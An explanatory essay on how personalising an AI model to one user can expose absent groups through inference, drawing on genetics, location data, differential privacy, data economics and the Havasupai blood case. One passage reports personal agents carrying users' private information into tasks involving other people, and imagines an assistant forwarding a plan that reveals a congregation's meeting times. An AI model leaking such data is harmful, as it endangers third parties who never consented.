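# Aligning AI to individual users when its inferences harm groups

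## How can serving one user harm a group?

Personalised alignment means fitting an AI model's behaviour to one user's preferences, values and data. The assistant draws conclusions from what the user shares, and some of these also concern other people. A group inference is a conclusion about what members of a group have, do or are likely to do, drawn from data about some of them. It may help the user a great deal, but it may also expose or disadvantage absent people, meaning people outside the conversation whom the assistant's inferences or answers affect. The user can consent to the use of their own data but has no obvious authority to consent for anyone else.

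In case A, a user of Ashkenazi Jewish descent uploads DNA results and a family history to an assistant and asks for their cancer risk. Such requests are now ordinary. *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that ChatGPT Health was rolling out to American users aged 18 and over. *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (CBS News, 2026) gave health and AI experts' arguments for and against using it.

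The user's descent matters medically because certain variants of two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, sharply raise the risk of several cancers. According to *Identifying Ashkenazi Jewish BRCA1/2 founder variants*, between 1 in 300 and 1 in 800 people in the general population carry a harmful variant, while about 1 in 40 Ashkenazi Jews carry one of three "founder" variants inherited from common ancestors. Knowing the user's descent therefore raises the assistant's starting estimate of their risk of carrying one by a factor of 7.5 to 20. A woman with such a variant has a 45–85% chance of breast cancer by the age of 70 and up to a 46% chance of ovarian cancer. Closer surveillance and preventive surgery can greatly reduce both risks, so the group inference may save this user's life.

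In case B, a member of a small migrant congregation gives an assistant several months of phone location data and asks for help planning the week. The phone has been at the same address every Friday evening and most Sunday mornings, so the data show where and when the congregation meets. The user gets a better plan, but a hostile neighbour or an immigration officer might use the same information to target the congregation.

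Both users consent, and both benefit. Neither has any wish to hurt the people they belong with.

### Three routes to group harm

A conversation like these can harm a group by contributing to a generalisation about it, by applying one, or by producing an answer that someone then acts on. These routes often overlap, but they depend on different facts.

One route to harm is contribution, in which the user's data help to build the generalisation. *A scalable, aggregated genotypic–phenotypic database for human disease variation* describes a collection of genetic test results that anyone can filter. Filtering for the three Ashkenazi founder variants returns 360 people. Each of them made little difference to the resulting statistics, but the statistics exist only because carriers agreed to share their results. The inference also works in reverse. Of the 360 carriers, 74% were of Ashkenazi descent,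 so one of these variants in a DNA file is evidence of the owner's ancestry, though how strong depends on who is in the database, which may not resemble the general population. A user contributes in this way only if somebody keeps the data and pools them. If the provider in case A discards the upload once the assistant has answered, the user has contributed nothing to generalisations about Ashkenazi Jews. Case B needs no pooling, because data from one phone are enough to establish the place and time, though not who else was in the room.

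Application means using an existing generalisation on the group's members, including those who never shared anything. This is often good for them. The assistant in case A does it when it starts from 1 in 40, and doctors do it too. *Identifying Ashkenazi Jewish BRCA1/2 founder variants* describes American guidelines that sometimes use Ashkenazi ancestry as a reason to recommend screening for someone with a personal or family history of a single breast cancer. But an insurer or an employer could apply the same figure to an applicant with a Jewish surname. About 39 in 40 Ashkenazi Jews carry none of the three variants, so treating the surname as a sign of carrying one would be wrong for nearly all of them. Even among carriers, it would be a poor guide to illness. More than three-quarters of the carriers in the database reported no personal history of any of eight common hereditary cancers, at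 an average age of just under 50, although some may fall ill later.

Accurate inferences can also harm a group. The congregation's timetable is useful to someone who wants to find its members because it is accurate.

An answer can also lead the user or someone else to act against the group. In case B, the assistant might write the address and the hour into a weekly plan, and the user might forward the plan to an employer who asked about free evenings. Nobody before the plan's final reader needs to intend any harm. The assistant may even forward the plan itself. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes personal agents with access to a user's email, documents and calendar that carried private information into tasks involving other people. In case A, action against the group seems unlikely when users ask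 about their own DNA. It is more likely if an underwriter uploads an applicant's file, because the underwriter is then the user the assistant is there to serve.

### Inference and disclosure

Disclosure passes on a fact that somebody already holds, whereas inference produces a fact, or a probability, that nobody had stated. In case B, the user disclosed a list of coordinates and times, and the assistant worked out the congregation's timetable from it. No member of the congregation, including the user, had ever disclosed that timetable.

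Privacy research makes a similar distinction. In *IDP-Bench*, Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) adopt a scheme that separates improper sharing, where someone discloses data about several people without proper assent, from improper processing, where analysis or inference exposes private information about others that nobody meant to reveal. They also note that location data can reveal a companion's whereabouts and genomic data a relative's traits, so one person's privacy depends on what others disclose. The difference between sharing and processing matters for consent because a user who hands over a group photograph can see who is in it, while one who hands over six months of coordinates may have no idea what can be inferred from them, and so can hardly be said to have agreed to those inferences, even on their own behalf.

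### Why assistants are built around one person

Chen and colleagues use the term "single-user assumption" for organising an assistant's information and authority around one primary user. The assistant keeps one memory, adapts its tone to one person and takes that person's goals as its task. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this assumption comes partly from product design but is also built into training.

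The standard chat template has one role for the system's instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant. If three people speak, the software normally combines their words under the single user role, perhaps with names attached. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that would score well. Yang and colleagues point out that this typically reduces all preferences to one number. That number can still reflect some concern for outsiders if raters mark down answers that would hurt them, but the model has no separate record of who gains from an answer and who loses.

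Ordinary alignment at least combines several raters' judgements into that number, whereas personalised alignment bases it on one person's approval. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes personalisation as changing what a language model estimates from p(next word | preceding words) to p(next word | preceding words, user). The user's identity, preferences and history then help determine every word of the answer.

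A recent method shows what this can mean for everybody else. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, give people a 57-item questionnaire and compute how much each person cares about 19 basic values, relative to that person's own average. For each query, another model rates how relevant each value is (0, 0.5 or 1). The system multiplies the two,

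sᵥ = uᵥ · rᵥ,

where uᵥ is the importance of value v to the user and rᵥ its relevance to the query, and it steers the answer towards the two values with the highest products. The prompt also names up to two relevant values that the user ranks below their own average, so that the model gives them less weight. Now, some of the 19 values concern the welfare of other people. Under this scheme such concern enters as one more of the user's priorities, and where the user ranks it low, the method turns it down. That is no defect by the authors' own standard, since they set out to make answers express the user's priorities and grade them on that and on logical quality. But a congregation whose safety depended on the answer would be relying on the user's questionnaire.

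Nor does it bring absent people in simply to add more users. Yang and colleagues model a shared assistant as one that chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σᵢ αᵢVᵢ(a),

where Vᵢ(a) measures how well the action serves user i and αᵢ is the priority which the assistant must give that user, subject to rules about whose instructions prevail and who may see what. The sum runs over the people who interact with the assistant. The rest of the congregation has no term in it. A developer could protect them through the rules instead, for instance by forbidding the assistant to pass on places of worship, but then somebody has to have thought of them beforehand.

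### What earlier accounts of personalisation counted

Kirk and colleagues wrote when ChatGPT had only just gained a memory, and their list of risks shaped much of the later discussion. They named five risks to society: unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, the displacement of workers, and environmental costs. They listed profiling and privacy as risks to individuals, and were mainly concerned with the privacy of the user whose data the system collects. Under malicious use, they include a person who adapts a model to produce misogynistic comments, which harms a group by the route of action, but with a hostile user. They also warn that effects on individuals accumulate into effects on society. Their examples do not include a well-meaning user whose data expose a community. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) names only two societal risks, polarisation and unequal access.

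Experiments have also focused mostly on the user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier sessions, one had a profile from an intake survey, and one had no personal information. In all three conditions, participants came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more useful, so repeated exposure rather than personalisation seems to account for most of the change. The result most relevant to groups is weaker. The number of personal details in participants' messages rose by about 0.16 a session without personalisation and by about 0.25 with memory. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference in overall averages (3.34 details against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. If the result holds up, an assistant with memory draws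 out more of the personal details on which inferences are based.

The study could not have detected harm to a group in any case, because its outcome measures covered only the participants, even though every conversation was about their dealings with other people. Akbulut and colleagues also instructed the models to use what participants had stated and not to speculate further, so the design excluded inference, which is at issue in cases A and B.

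Research on other people's exposure is growing fast. Of the 58 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 53 date from 2025 or 2026. Most of this research concerns people who deal with the assistant directly, such as colleagues who share an account. Chen and colleagues classified 123 appearances of people other than the primary user, and in only eight did someone become involved purely because the user's data contained information about them. Even in those eight, a message or a file described the individual. But an insurer could treat a stranger of Ashkenazi descent differently because of a pattern in other people's DNA, even though no user's files mention that stranger.

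### Groups and their interests

So far, "group" has meant two different things. An organised group, such as a tribe or a congregation, is one whose members know they are a group and can act together. A statistical group, such as smokers, consists of people who share a feature but have no common awareness or organisation. The congregation in case B is organised, so its members could meet to discuss phone data if someone told them there was a reason to.

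Case A is harder to place. People of Ashkenazi descent have synagogues and charities, and many feel a strong common identity, but no organisation includes them all. The carriers of a founder variant are closer to a purely statistical group, and not all of them belong to the community. About a quarter of the carriers in the database were not recorded as Ashkenazi, and *Identifying Ashkenazi Jewish BRCA1/2 founder variants* is about carriers who do not report Jewish ancestry. These people could not speak up as members because they do not know they are members. The two kinds of group are best seen as ends of a scale, and a group can move along it. For example, carriers who learn of their status may find one another and organise.

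A collective interest is an interest that people have as members of a group, whether or not it reduces to their separate interests. The congregation has a collective interest in meeting unobserved. No member can secure this alone, because one member's phone is enough to reveal the meeting. In case A, it is easier to add up separate interests, such as each carrier's wish to avoid higher premiums. Philosophers disagree over whether a group of that sort can hold a right to privacy, but an interest may matter to what an assistant ought to do even if no right protects it.

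Secrecy does not always serve a group's interests. Ashkenazi Jews as a group have much to gain from accurate knowledge of BRCA variants, which exists because enough people shared their results. The congregation might want newly arrived families to know exactly where it meets. An assistant that assumed every group wants concealment would sometimes be wrong.

In both cases the user belongs to the group but does not necessarily speak for it. The user in case B came for a weekly plan and may never have noticed what the coordinates show, and the user in case A has a pressing medical reason to think about one person's risk. Their requests are legitimate, and their consent is valid but limited. This leaves open what a model should do about an interest that no present user represents.

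## How does one person's data reveal other people?

A privacy dependency exists when one person's privacy depends on what other people disclose. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) sorts these dependencies by whether a social tie, a similarity or a difference connects the person who discloses to the person exposed. The exposed person can do little about any of them by refusing to share their own data, though the reason differs for each kind.

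### Ties, similarity and difference

In a tie-based dependency, an observer learns about Bob through his relationship with Alice. Neither needs to know the relationship exists. Natalie Ram's 2022 review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, lists four ways this happens. Alice may pass on information about Bob. A device that records Alice may also record Bob, as police body cameras do. Barocas and Levy call this "bycatch". An observer who knows Alice may work out who an unnamed Bob is. Investigators may treat Bob's tie to Alice as a reason to start watching him.

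Social ties can expose many people at once. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 270,000 Facebook users downloaded an app from which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained useful information about some 50 million other people, or roughly 185 people who had not consented for each user who had. Case B is a tie-based dependency on a smaller scale, in which a request for a weekly plan incidentally reveals the congregation's timetable.

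In a similarity-based dependency, an observer knows something about Alice and attributes it to Bob because the two are alike, even if they have never met. They may keep similar company, share a visible characteristic such as age or race, or share something neither would consider a trait, such as the browsing habits that advertisers use. Insurance is the standard example, since a firm sets Bob's premium from the claims of people like him. Judging an applicant's cancer risk by a Jewish surname, as in case A, relies on the same dependency. Many people feel that they deserve to be judged individually, but Barocas and Levy accept that nobody can avoid generalisations altogether. They also point out that very fine distinctions can be as troubling as coarse ones. People who share an obscure feature are unlikely to feel solidarity and therefore unlikely to resist together.

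Difference-based dependencies reveal something about a person by contrast with people who have disclosed their information. If everyone else in an office accounts for their movements, suspicion falls on the one person who has not. If thousands of people share ordinary bank records, an unusual record stands out. And if most people disclose, silence starts to look like an admission. Suppose that 10% of a group have a stigmatised condition, and that 90% of those without it answer a survey about it but only half of those with it do. About 36% of those who stay silent then have the condition, so declining to answer more than triples an observer's estimate of the chance that a member has it. Ram cites the US National Security Agency, which has treated encryption itself as grounds for keeping and analysing a message.

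### Relatives who never took a DNA test

Barocas and Levy chose genetic data as their case study because all three dependencies arise there. Of the three, researchers have measured kinship best. *A Bronx rape went unsolved for 20 years* (Max, 2026) reports on a man sentenced in September to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said that investigators had found a distant relative's profile on a genealogy site, matched it to crime-scene DNA and built out the family tree until they reached him. The method works even if the suspect has never taken a DNA test.

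It works because relatives inherit identical stretches of DNA from their common ancestors. Becerra-Loaiza, González-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy*, give the expected proportion that two people share as

r = Σ (1/2)ᵏ,

where k is the number of parent-to-child steps along a line of descent connecting them, and the sum covers every such line. Third cousins have two great-great-grandparents in common, and eight steps separate them through each, so they share on average 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%. The actual amount varies a good deal by chance, but it often includes segments long enough for a matching program to find.

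Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) studied 1.28 million people who had used consumer DNA tests in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*. They projected that about 60% of searches for someone of European descent would find a third cousin or closer. Coverage rises steeply as a database grows. They estimated, as quoted in *A cost–benefit analysis for use of large SNP panels*, that a database with 2% of American adults of European descent, about 3 million people, would give more than 99% of that population a third-cousin match and more than 65% a second-cousin match.

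Such a small share of the population is enough because people have many distant cousins. Suppose someone has 250 third cousins and each has a 2% chance of being in the database, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them is in it is 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.6%. One cousin's decision to stay out barely changes that figure, and the person searched for has no say in what the others do.

The databases have grown since 2018. *Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs* (Tjader, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 53 million people worldwide had allowed five large testing companies to share their DNA data by 2025. It also cites a count of more than 1,600 publicised cases, including unidentified remains, that investigators had solved with the method. But police can search only the databases that permit it. GEDmatch, one of the sites they use, holds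 about 2 million profiles according to *Past, Present and Future Perspectives of Forensic Genetics*, so police may still be some way from being able to find a cousin for nearly everyone.

A match in a genealogy database is only a lead. Investigators still have to reconstruct the family tree and then test the suspect's DNA directly, and Becerra-Loaiza and colleagues note that adoption, name changes and missing records can all stop them. These databases heavily overrepresent Americans of European ancestry, so the method exposes that group much more than others.

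Ashkenazi Jews share an unusually large amount of DNA with one another through common ancestors. *Cryptic Distant Relatives Are Common in Both Isolated and Cosmopolitan Genetic Samples* (Henn, Hon and colleagues, 2012) found that the average amount shared differs by several orders of magnitude between groups such as Ashkenazi Jews or Finns and populations defined by continent. The user in case A would therefore probably match a great many strangers, but each match would be harder to interpret, because two people in a closely related population can share a good deal of DNA without having a recent common ancestor.

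DNA reveals relatives' traits as well as their identities. In *My sister's keeper*, Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) inferred a sibling's genotype with 91.9% accuracy at sites in the genome where one child had two copies of the common variant and the rarer variant made up no more than 20% of copies in the population. Much of that accuracy comes from how common the variant is, not from kinship. Where the rarer variant makes up 10% of copies, a stranger has an 81% chance of having two copies of the common one (0.9 × 0.9) and the child's full sibling has about a 90% chance, so kinship adds about nine percentage points.

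Family relationship matters far more with rare variants. If the user in case A has inherited a founder variant, each full sibling has about a 50% chance of carrying it too, compared with 1 in 40 for Ashkenazi Jews in general. An identical twin almost certainly carries it. The most sensitive fact in the upload therefore also reveals a lot about a few identifiable people who are not in the conversation.

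The public seems to care about such relatives, although the evidence is somewhat indirect. Tjader and colleagues had 1,123 American adults choose between hypothetical police programmes. The privacy of relatives accounted for 33% of the weight in their choices and the privacy of the testing companies' customers for 1%. But the question about relatives concerned whether police might collect their DNA voluntarily, by warrant or in secret. The responses showed a strong dislike of secret collection, but not whether people mind what a cousin's existing profile reveals, and 88% of respondents thought it acceptable, at least on rare occasions, to investigate crimes in this way.

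### Why one refusal changes so little

With similarity-based dependencies, a refusal fails for a statistical reason. Take a group of 9,000 people, of whom 900 consent to share their data, and suppose that 10% of those 900 have some trait. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate from a sample is likely to stray from the true figure, is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 900) = 0.01,

or one percentage point. Anyone with the data can therefore put the rate for the whole group at 10%, give or take about two points. That estimate applies equally to the 8,100 who did not consent, about 810 of whom will have the trait.

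If one of the 900 people withdraws, the standard error rises from 1 percentage point to about 1.0006, and the estimate moves by at most a tenth of a point. If half withdraw, the standard error is still only 1.4 points. Even with just 90 people left, an observer could place the rate between about 4% and 16%. Nearly everyone would have to refuse to keep the rate unknown, and no member can bring that about alone.

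This calculation assumes that the people who consent are typical of the group. If members with a family history of a disease are more likely to take part, the estimate will be too high, and it will still be applied to members who refused. Their refusal may even add to the error, because their data would have corrected it.

In case B, where one phone is enough, the group is unlikely to keep its privacy. If the congregation has 50 members and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping their location private, the chance that all 50 do so is only about 8%. Inferential privacy, the extent to which sensitive facts cannot be inferred from the available data, therefore depends on the members' combined behavior, as it does with a group rate.

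### What differential privacy does and does not hide

Differential privacy is the best-known technical answer to the risks of taking part in a dataset. It guarantees that a published result barely changes whether or not any one person's data are included. Formally, a procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of possible results S,

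Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, including one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.11. At ε = 1, the limit is about 2.72.

To meet this standard when publishing a count, the data holder adds random noise whose typical size is proportional to 1/ε. In the example above, 90 of the 900 people have the trait. With the usual kind of noise, the published count would typically be off by about 14 people at ε = 0.1, or 1.6 percentage points, and by one to two people at ε = 1. This is enough to hide whether a particular member took part, but the group's rate remains visible. In a sample a hundred times larger, even the noise at ε = 0.1 would shift the rate by less than 0.02 points.

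The limit is deliberate. In the standard example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who reads it raises a smoker's premium. The study makes the smoker worse off whether or not the smoker took part. Differential privacy guarantees that taking part makes almost no difference, but it cannot guarantee that the study will have no consequences for smokers, because a method that blocked the inference about smokers would also have to suppress the finding.

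Nor does the guarantee stretch to cover a whole group. Applying the inequality once for each of k people gives a limit of e^(kε). For all 900 participants at ε = 0.1 that is e⁹⁰, a number with 40 digits, which is no limit at all in practice. (Attribute privacy, a related idea, tries instead to hide properties of the dataset as a whole.)

Cormode (2018), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, a paper that first appeared in 2010, tested how much an observer can still learn about individuals from such protected statistics. The experiment used two public datasets, a census-like survey of 30,718 adults and a 1997 survey of 10,108 internet users. Cormode took counts from each, added the noise that differential privacy requires, and used the noisy counts to build a simple classifier. To guess someone's marital status, for instance, the classifier chose the status s with the highest value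 of

Pr[s] · Πᵢ Pr[tᵢ | s],

where the tᵢ are facts that an acquaintance might know, such as the person's sex, education and working hours. It therefore combined how common each status was with how common the person's other characteristics were among people of that status.

The guesses lost accuracy only gradually as Cormode added noise, and they kept some even at ε = 0.01, a far stricter setting than the 0.1 to 1 used in earlier work. The classifier gave one marital status a probability above 80% for about a quarter of the people in the adult survey, but it was that confident about occupation for only 1% of them. Across both datasets, accuracy on such high-confidence cases reached 85% in some tests. In the adult survey, Cormode also tested the classifier on people whose records had not been used to build it. It was about as accurate for them as for the people whose records had been used,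 so leaving their records out had not protected them.

The result does not depend on the old datasets or the basic classifier. Cormode explains that the noise is large compared with one person's contribution but small compared with the pattern that emerges from thousands of people. A better model would typically find more of that pattern.

Whether this counts as a breach of privacy depends on the comparison used. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a disclosure occurs whenever releasing a statistic lets someone determine something about a person more accurately than they could without it. Cormode's classifier and the smoking study both meet that definition. Differential privacy instead compares a world in which a person took part with one in which they did not, and by that comparison there is no breach. Cormode argues for taking Dalenius's definition seriously. An attacker who wants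 to know about a person's health does not care whether that person was in the study. The attacker could never have afforded to run a large genetic study alone, but can use its published results for free.

Many technical experts prefer the narrower view, which counts disclosure only for people in the dataset. For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked thirteen specialists how to measure the privacy of synthetic data, which are artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. Over three rounds of anonymous scoring, the panel agreed that disclosure of a person's attributes is meaningful only if that person is in the dataset, and that penalising accurate predictions about anyone else "requires a broader ethical framework". The organisers had recruited for technical expertise and deliberately left out patients' representatives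 and members of ethics committees. The panel was therefore defining the limits of its own subject, and the paper explicitly says that releasing data can harm people who are not in the dataset.

In practice, however, the panel's recommendations hide that harm. The panel also endorsed measuring disclosure relative to a baseline, which is how well the data predict people who were not included. If an observer could use a synthetic dataset to guess a diagnosis correctly for 85% of participants and 84% of outsiders, the relative measure would show a disclosure of one percentage point. The more accurately the data predict outsiders, the safer they look by this measure. It is a sensible way to check whether participants run an extra risk, but an organisation that read the result as a measure of the group's safety would be misled.

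Protecting the people who contribute data can even increase what others learn about people who don't. *You Still See Me* (2024) argues this about federated learning, which trains a model without collecting users' data in one place, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. Both can make otherwise inaccessible data available, and the resulting AI systems can intrude on people who were never in the training data. For example, a congregation might reasonably agree to share its members' health records only under such protection, and those records could then allow inferences about similar congregations that nobody could have drawn before.

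### Why people part with their data too cheaply

If other people's data already reveal much of what someone would like to hide, that person has less reason to hide the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues published an economic model of this effect in 2022. In the model, each person has a trait that a platform wants to predict, and can sell the platform a noisy signal of it. The person's loss of privacy is how much the platform's uncertainty about the trait falls.

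Take two people whose traits each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Each can share a signal equal to their trait plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. If neither shares, the platform's uncertainty about the second person is the full variance of 1. If the second person alone shares, the signal explains

1² / (1 + 1) = 0.50

of it. Suppose instead that the first person shares. Because the two traits are correlated, the first person's signal already explains

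0.8² / (1 + 1) = 0.32

of the variance in the second person's trait, before the second has done anything, and 0.68 is left. If the second person now shares as well, the extra loss is

0.68² / (1 + 0.68) ≈ 0.28.

The second person now loses only 0.28 units of privacy by sharing, instead of the 0.50 they would have lost if the first person had not shared. If they value each unit of privacy at an amount of money v, the platform can buy their data for 0.28v instead of 0.50v. The same is true of the first person if the second is going to share. The platform can therefore buy both people's data for about 0.55v, slightly more than the 0.50v it would pay for one person's data alone. At correlations above about 0.85, buying both people's data costs less than buying only one person's.

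A low price leads to too much sharing because it covers only the privacy each person loses beyond what the other's sale already reveals. Suppose the platform values each unit of information at 1 and both people value each unit of their privacy at 1.5, so it would be better overall if neither sold. If both sell, each loses about 0.60 units of privacy, worth 0.89 to them, and is paid 0.41. The platform gains 0.36, each person is worse off by 0.48, and the net loss across all three is about 0.60. Both people still have a reason to accept, because the other's sale reveals 0.32 units of their information whether or not they sell.

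They could avoid this by both refusing. At a price of 0.41, neither would want to sell if the other were sure to refuse, because selling alone would cost 0.75. The model excludes that outcome by assuming that, when several outcomes are stable, the platform gets the one it prefers. This assumption favors the platform less than it may seem. The platform could offer one person slightly more than 0.75, which is worth accepting whatever the other does, and then offer the other 0.41. The total of about 1.16 would still be just below the 1.19 that the information is worth to the platform, so an agreement to refuse would hold only if it bound both people.

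Differences in how much people value privacy create a further problem. In the model, anyone who values their privacy less than the platform values their information always sells. If that person's data are correlated with those of someone who values privacy highly enough, the market outcome is inefficient, and in some cases closing the market would increase total welfare. Case B has this structure. A member with secure citizenship may not mind sharing location data, while another member could lose a great deal if immigration officers learn where the congregation meets. The first member might share the data in exchange for no more than a convenient weekly plan, and that exchange does not account for the second member's loss at all.

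In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, even people who value privacy highly can be expected to accept a low price for their data if they believe others have already revealed most of what there is to know. This weakens the common argument that giving up data for so little shows people do not really value privacy. For the same reason, users' willingness to share with an assistant is poor evidence of how much they, or people like them, would pay to prevent the inference.

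Competition between platforms does not reliably help, and in the model it can make matters worse. One remedy proposed with the model is an intermediary that transforms people's data before passing them on, so that what one person shares carries no information about anyone who has chosen not to share. This might work for shopping habits, where much of what a platform wants to know is specific to each person. It would help the congregation less. The user's Friday evenings reveal information about the other members because they spend them together, so to remove that information, the intermediary would have to remove the appointment from the user's own plan.

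Other economists have long argued that markets produce too little sharing, because data also benefit people who did not provide them, such as through better products and new discoveries. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, in *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), show that markets can produce either too much sharing or too little. Like Acemoglu and colleagues, they find too much sharing when each person's data largely repeat what others' data have revealed. But data can also be complementary. If everyone's signal contains the same error, one signal is of little use, but an analyst with many signals can identify and remove the error. Consumers may then gain from sharing even though no intermediary can profit from arranging it.

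Case A has some of both. An insurer estimating how many Ashkenazi applicants carry a founder variant learns almost nothing from the thousandth test result after seeing the first 999, so each contributor has little left to protect by holding out. But a doctor who wants to know how often carriers fall ill, and at what age, needs several hundred histories, because a single one is almost useless on its own. A rule that made it harder to contribute, to protect the group from the insurer, could also deprive its members of the knowledge they need to decide when to seek screening.

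## What harm have group inferences done?

Group inferences have stigmatised communities, given institutions a reason to treat their members worse, shown outsiders where to find them, and contradicted the communities' own accounts of who they are. There is often a good record of what people agreed to share and what someone inferred from it, but a much poorer record of how these inferences then affected the group.

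### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a Native American tribe of about 650 people, most of whom live in a village at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. By the late 1980s, diabetes had become widespread among them. In 1989, two Havasupai women asked John Martin for help, according to *Indian Givers*, a 2004 investigation by Phoenix New Times. Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, had known the tribe since the 1960s. Scientists had reported a genetic link to diabetes in another tribe, and a similar finding among the Havasupai might have let doctors warn people at risk. Martin recruited Therese Markow, a geneticist at the university, and in March 1990 the tribal council unanimously approved their work, which was listed on its agenda as a diabetes project.

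Markow was also interested in schizophrenia. In September 1989 she had asked a schizophrenia research charity to fund a study among the Havasupai, and in May 1990 it awarded her $92,880. Nobody told the council. Her application put the rate of schizophrenia in the tribe at 7%, seven times the American average, but Phoenix New Times could find no study behind the figure. That summer, a trainee psychiatrist working with Markow went through more than 100 of the village clinic's medical files at night, without the tribe's permission, and saw no unusual amount of mental illness.

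What the donors agreed to is still in dispute. In 1990, more than 100 of them signed a form on which the stated purpose was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". *Genetic Research among the Havasupai* (Sterling, 2011) reports that most had not completed high school, many spoke English as a second language, and all believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research. Markow testified that donors also heard a script that named diabetes, schizophrenia and depression as examples of the diseases to be studied. The Arizona Board of Regents, the university's governing board, quotes the script in the *Joint Answering Brief* (2008) it filed with Markow. The tribe disputes that every donor heard it, according to the Native American news outlet ICT. There may never have been any forms for the roughly 200 people who gave blood between 1991 and 1994. The graduate student who drew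 the blood told the university's investigator that he had not used them, but Markow said she had received dozens and lost them when she moved.

Even on Markow's account, the consent had limits. Neither the form nor the script would have led a donor to expect research on a people's migration thousands of years ago, since that is not a behavioural or medical disorder.

*The Havasu 'Baaja tribe and informed consent* (Caplan and Moreno, 2010) reports at least 400 blood samples from 180 people. The researchers found no genetic explanation for the tribe's diabetes. They went on to study inbreeding, and Martin co-authored one of the resulting papers. Other laboratories also received samples, and some used them to trace the tribe's origins. The tribal members who later sued counted 23 publications based on the blood, 15 of them about schizophrenia, inbreeding or migration.

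The tribe found out in early 2003, when Martin told a member, Carletta Tilousi, that a student was about to defend a dissertation based on Havasupai blood. Tilousi went to the presentation and heard the student say that her people had migrated from Asia. The Havasupai hold that they originated in the Grand Canyon. When Tilousi asked whether he had permission for the study, he said that, as far as he knew, he did not. That May, the tribal council banished all the university's professors and employees from the reservation, citing an invasion of the tribe's "rights to cultural privacy".

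The tribe and dozens of its members sued in 2004. *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (Burger, 2009) recounts that a federal judge dismissed the claim about informed consent but let claims of emotional distress and negligence proceed. A state court then threw out the lawsuits because the plaintiffs had not followed Arizona's rules on giving notice of claims against public bodies. An appeals court reversed that decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (Johnsen, 2008). In April 2010, the board settled before any jury had heard the evidence about what the donors had been told. It paid $700,000 to 41 members, returned the remaining blood, and promised scholarships and help with a new clinic, but admitted no liability. By then the university had spent $1.7 million on its defence, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, which also reported a public apology.

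### What the researchers' defenders said

According to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, Markow insisted that she had been "doing good science" and that the tribe would have lost at trial. Ken Iserson, a bioethicist at the University of Arizona, told Phoenix New Times that the consent form was adequate. He compared the complaints about migration research to the Scopes trial of 1925, in which Tennessee prosecuted a teacher for teaching evolution, and argued that a study should not change anyone's faith.

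In 2013 the science writer Ricki Lewis went further and argued that the schizophrenia research never took place, because Markow had published nothing on schizophrenia in the tribe. The anthropologist Jonathan Marks replied in *The Empire Strikes Back* (Anthropomics, 2013), quoting the report of the investigation the university had commissioned. Besides the charity's award, Markow had held a federal grant from 1992 to 1995. One of its two main goals was to test whether variation in certain genes among the Havasupai was associated with schizophrenia. Markow answered that the genes had turned out to vary too little for such a test.

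These accounts conflict less than the tone of the argument suggests. Markow obtained money to study schizophrenia in the tribe, her laboratory did the preliminary genetics, and the work stopped before it produced a finding about the disorder. The claim most likely to stigmatise the Havasupai, that 7% of them had schizophrenia, was therefore a premise of the research, not a result. A former research director of the Indian Health Service told Phoenix New Times that no small tribe wants a reputation as the "crazy tribe", and an unsupported figure in a grant application could help create that reputation.

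Iserson's objection is harder to answer. The theory that Native Americans' ancestors came from Asia rests on far more evidence than Havasupai blood, so the tribe could have kept its members' blood out of the evidence by refusing to take part, but it could not have prevented the conclusion. Still, much of Tilousi's objection was to the use of that blood. She complained that the researchers had challenged the tribe's identity "with our own blood".

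### How firm is the evidence of harm to the Havasupai?

The plaintiffs mainly claimed emotional harm, and the evidence for it is their own testimony. Bommersbach, who covered the dispute for Phoenix Magazine, described a donor who had started avoiding the village clinic. She also reported the claim by the tribe's lawyer that university officials had dismissed the injury because there were "no broken bones". In the 2008 appeal, the majority called the injury "necessarily subjective, deeply personal" and perhaps impossible for anyone but a jury to quantify (quoted in Turley, 2008).

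The tribe halted all medical and scientific research in the village, including a new project on diabetes and nutrition. *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* (Couzin-Frankel, 2010) reports that other tribes also began to refuse research because of the case.

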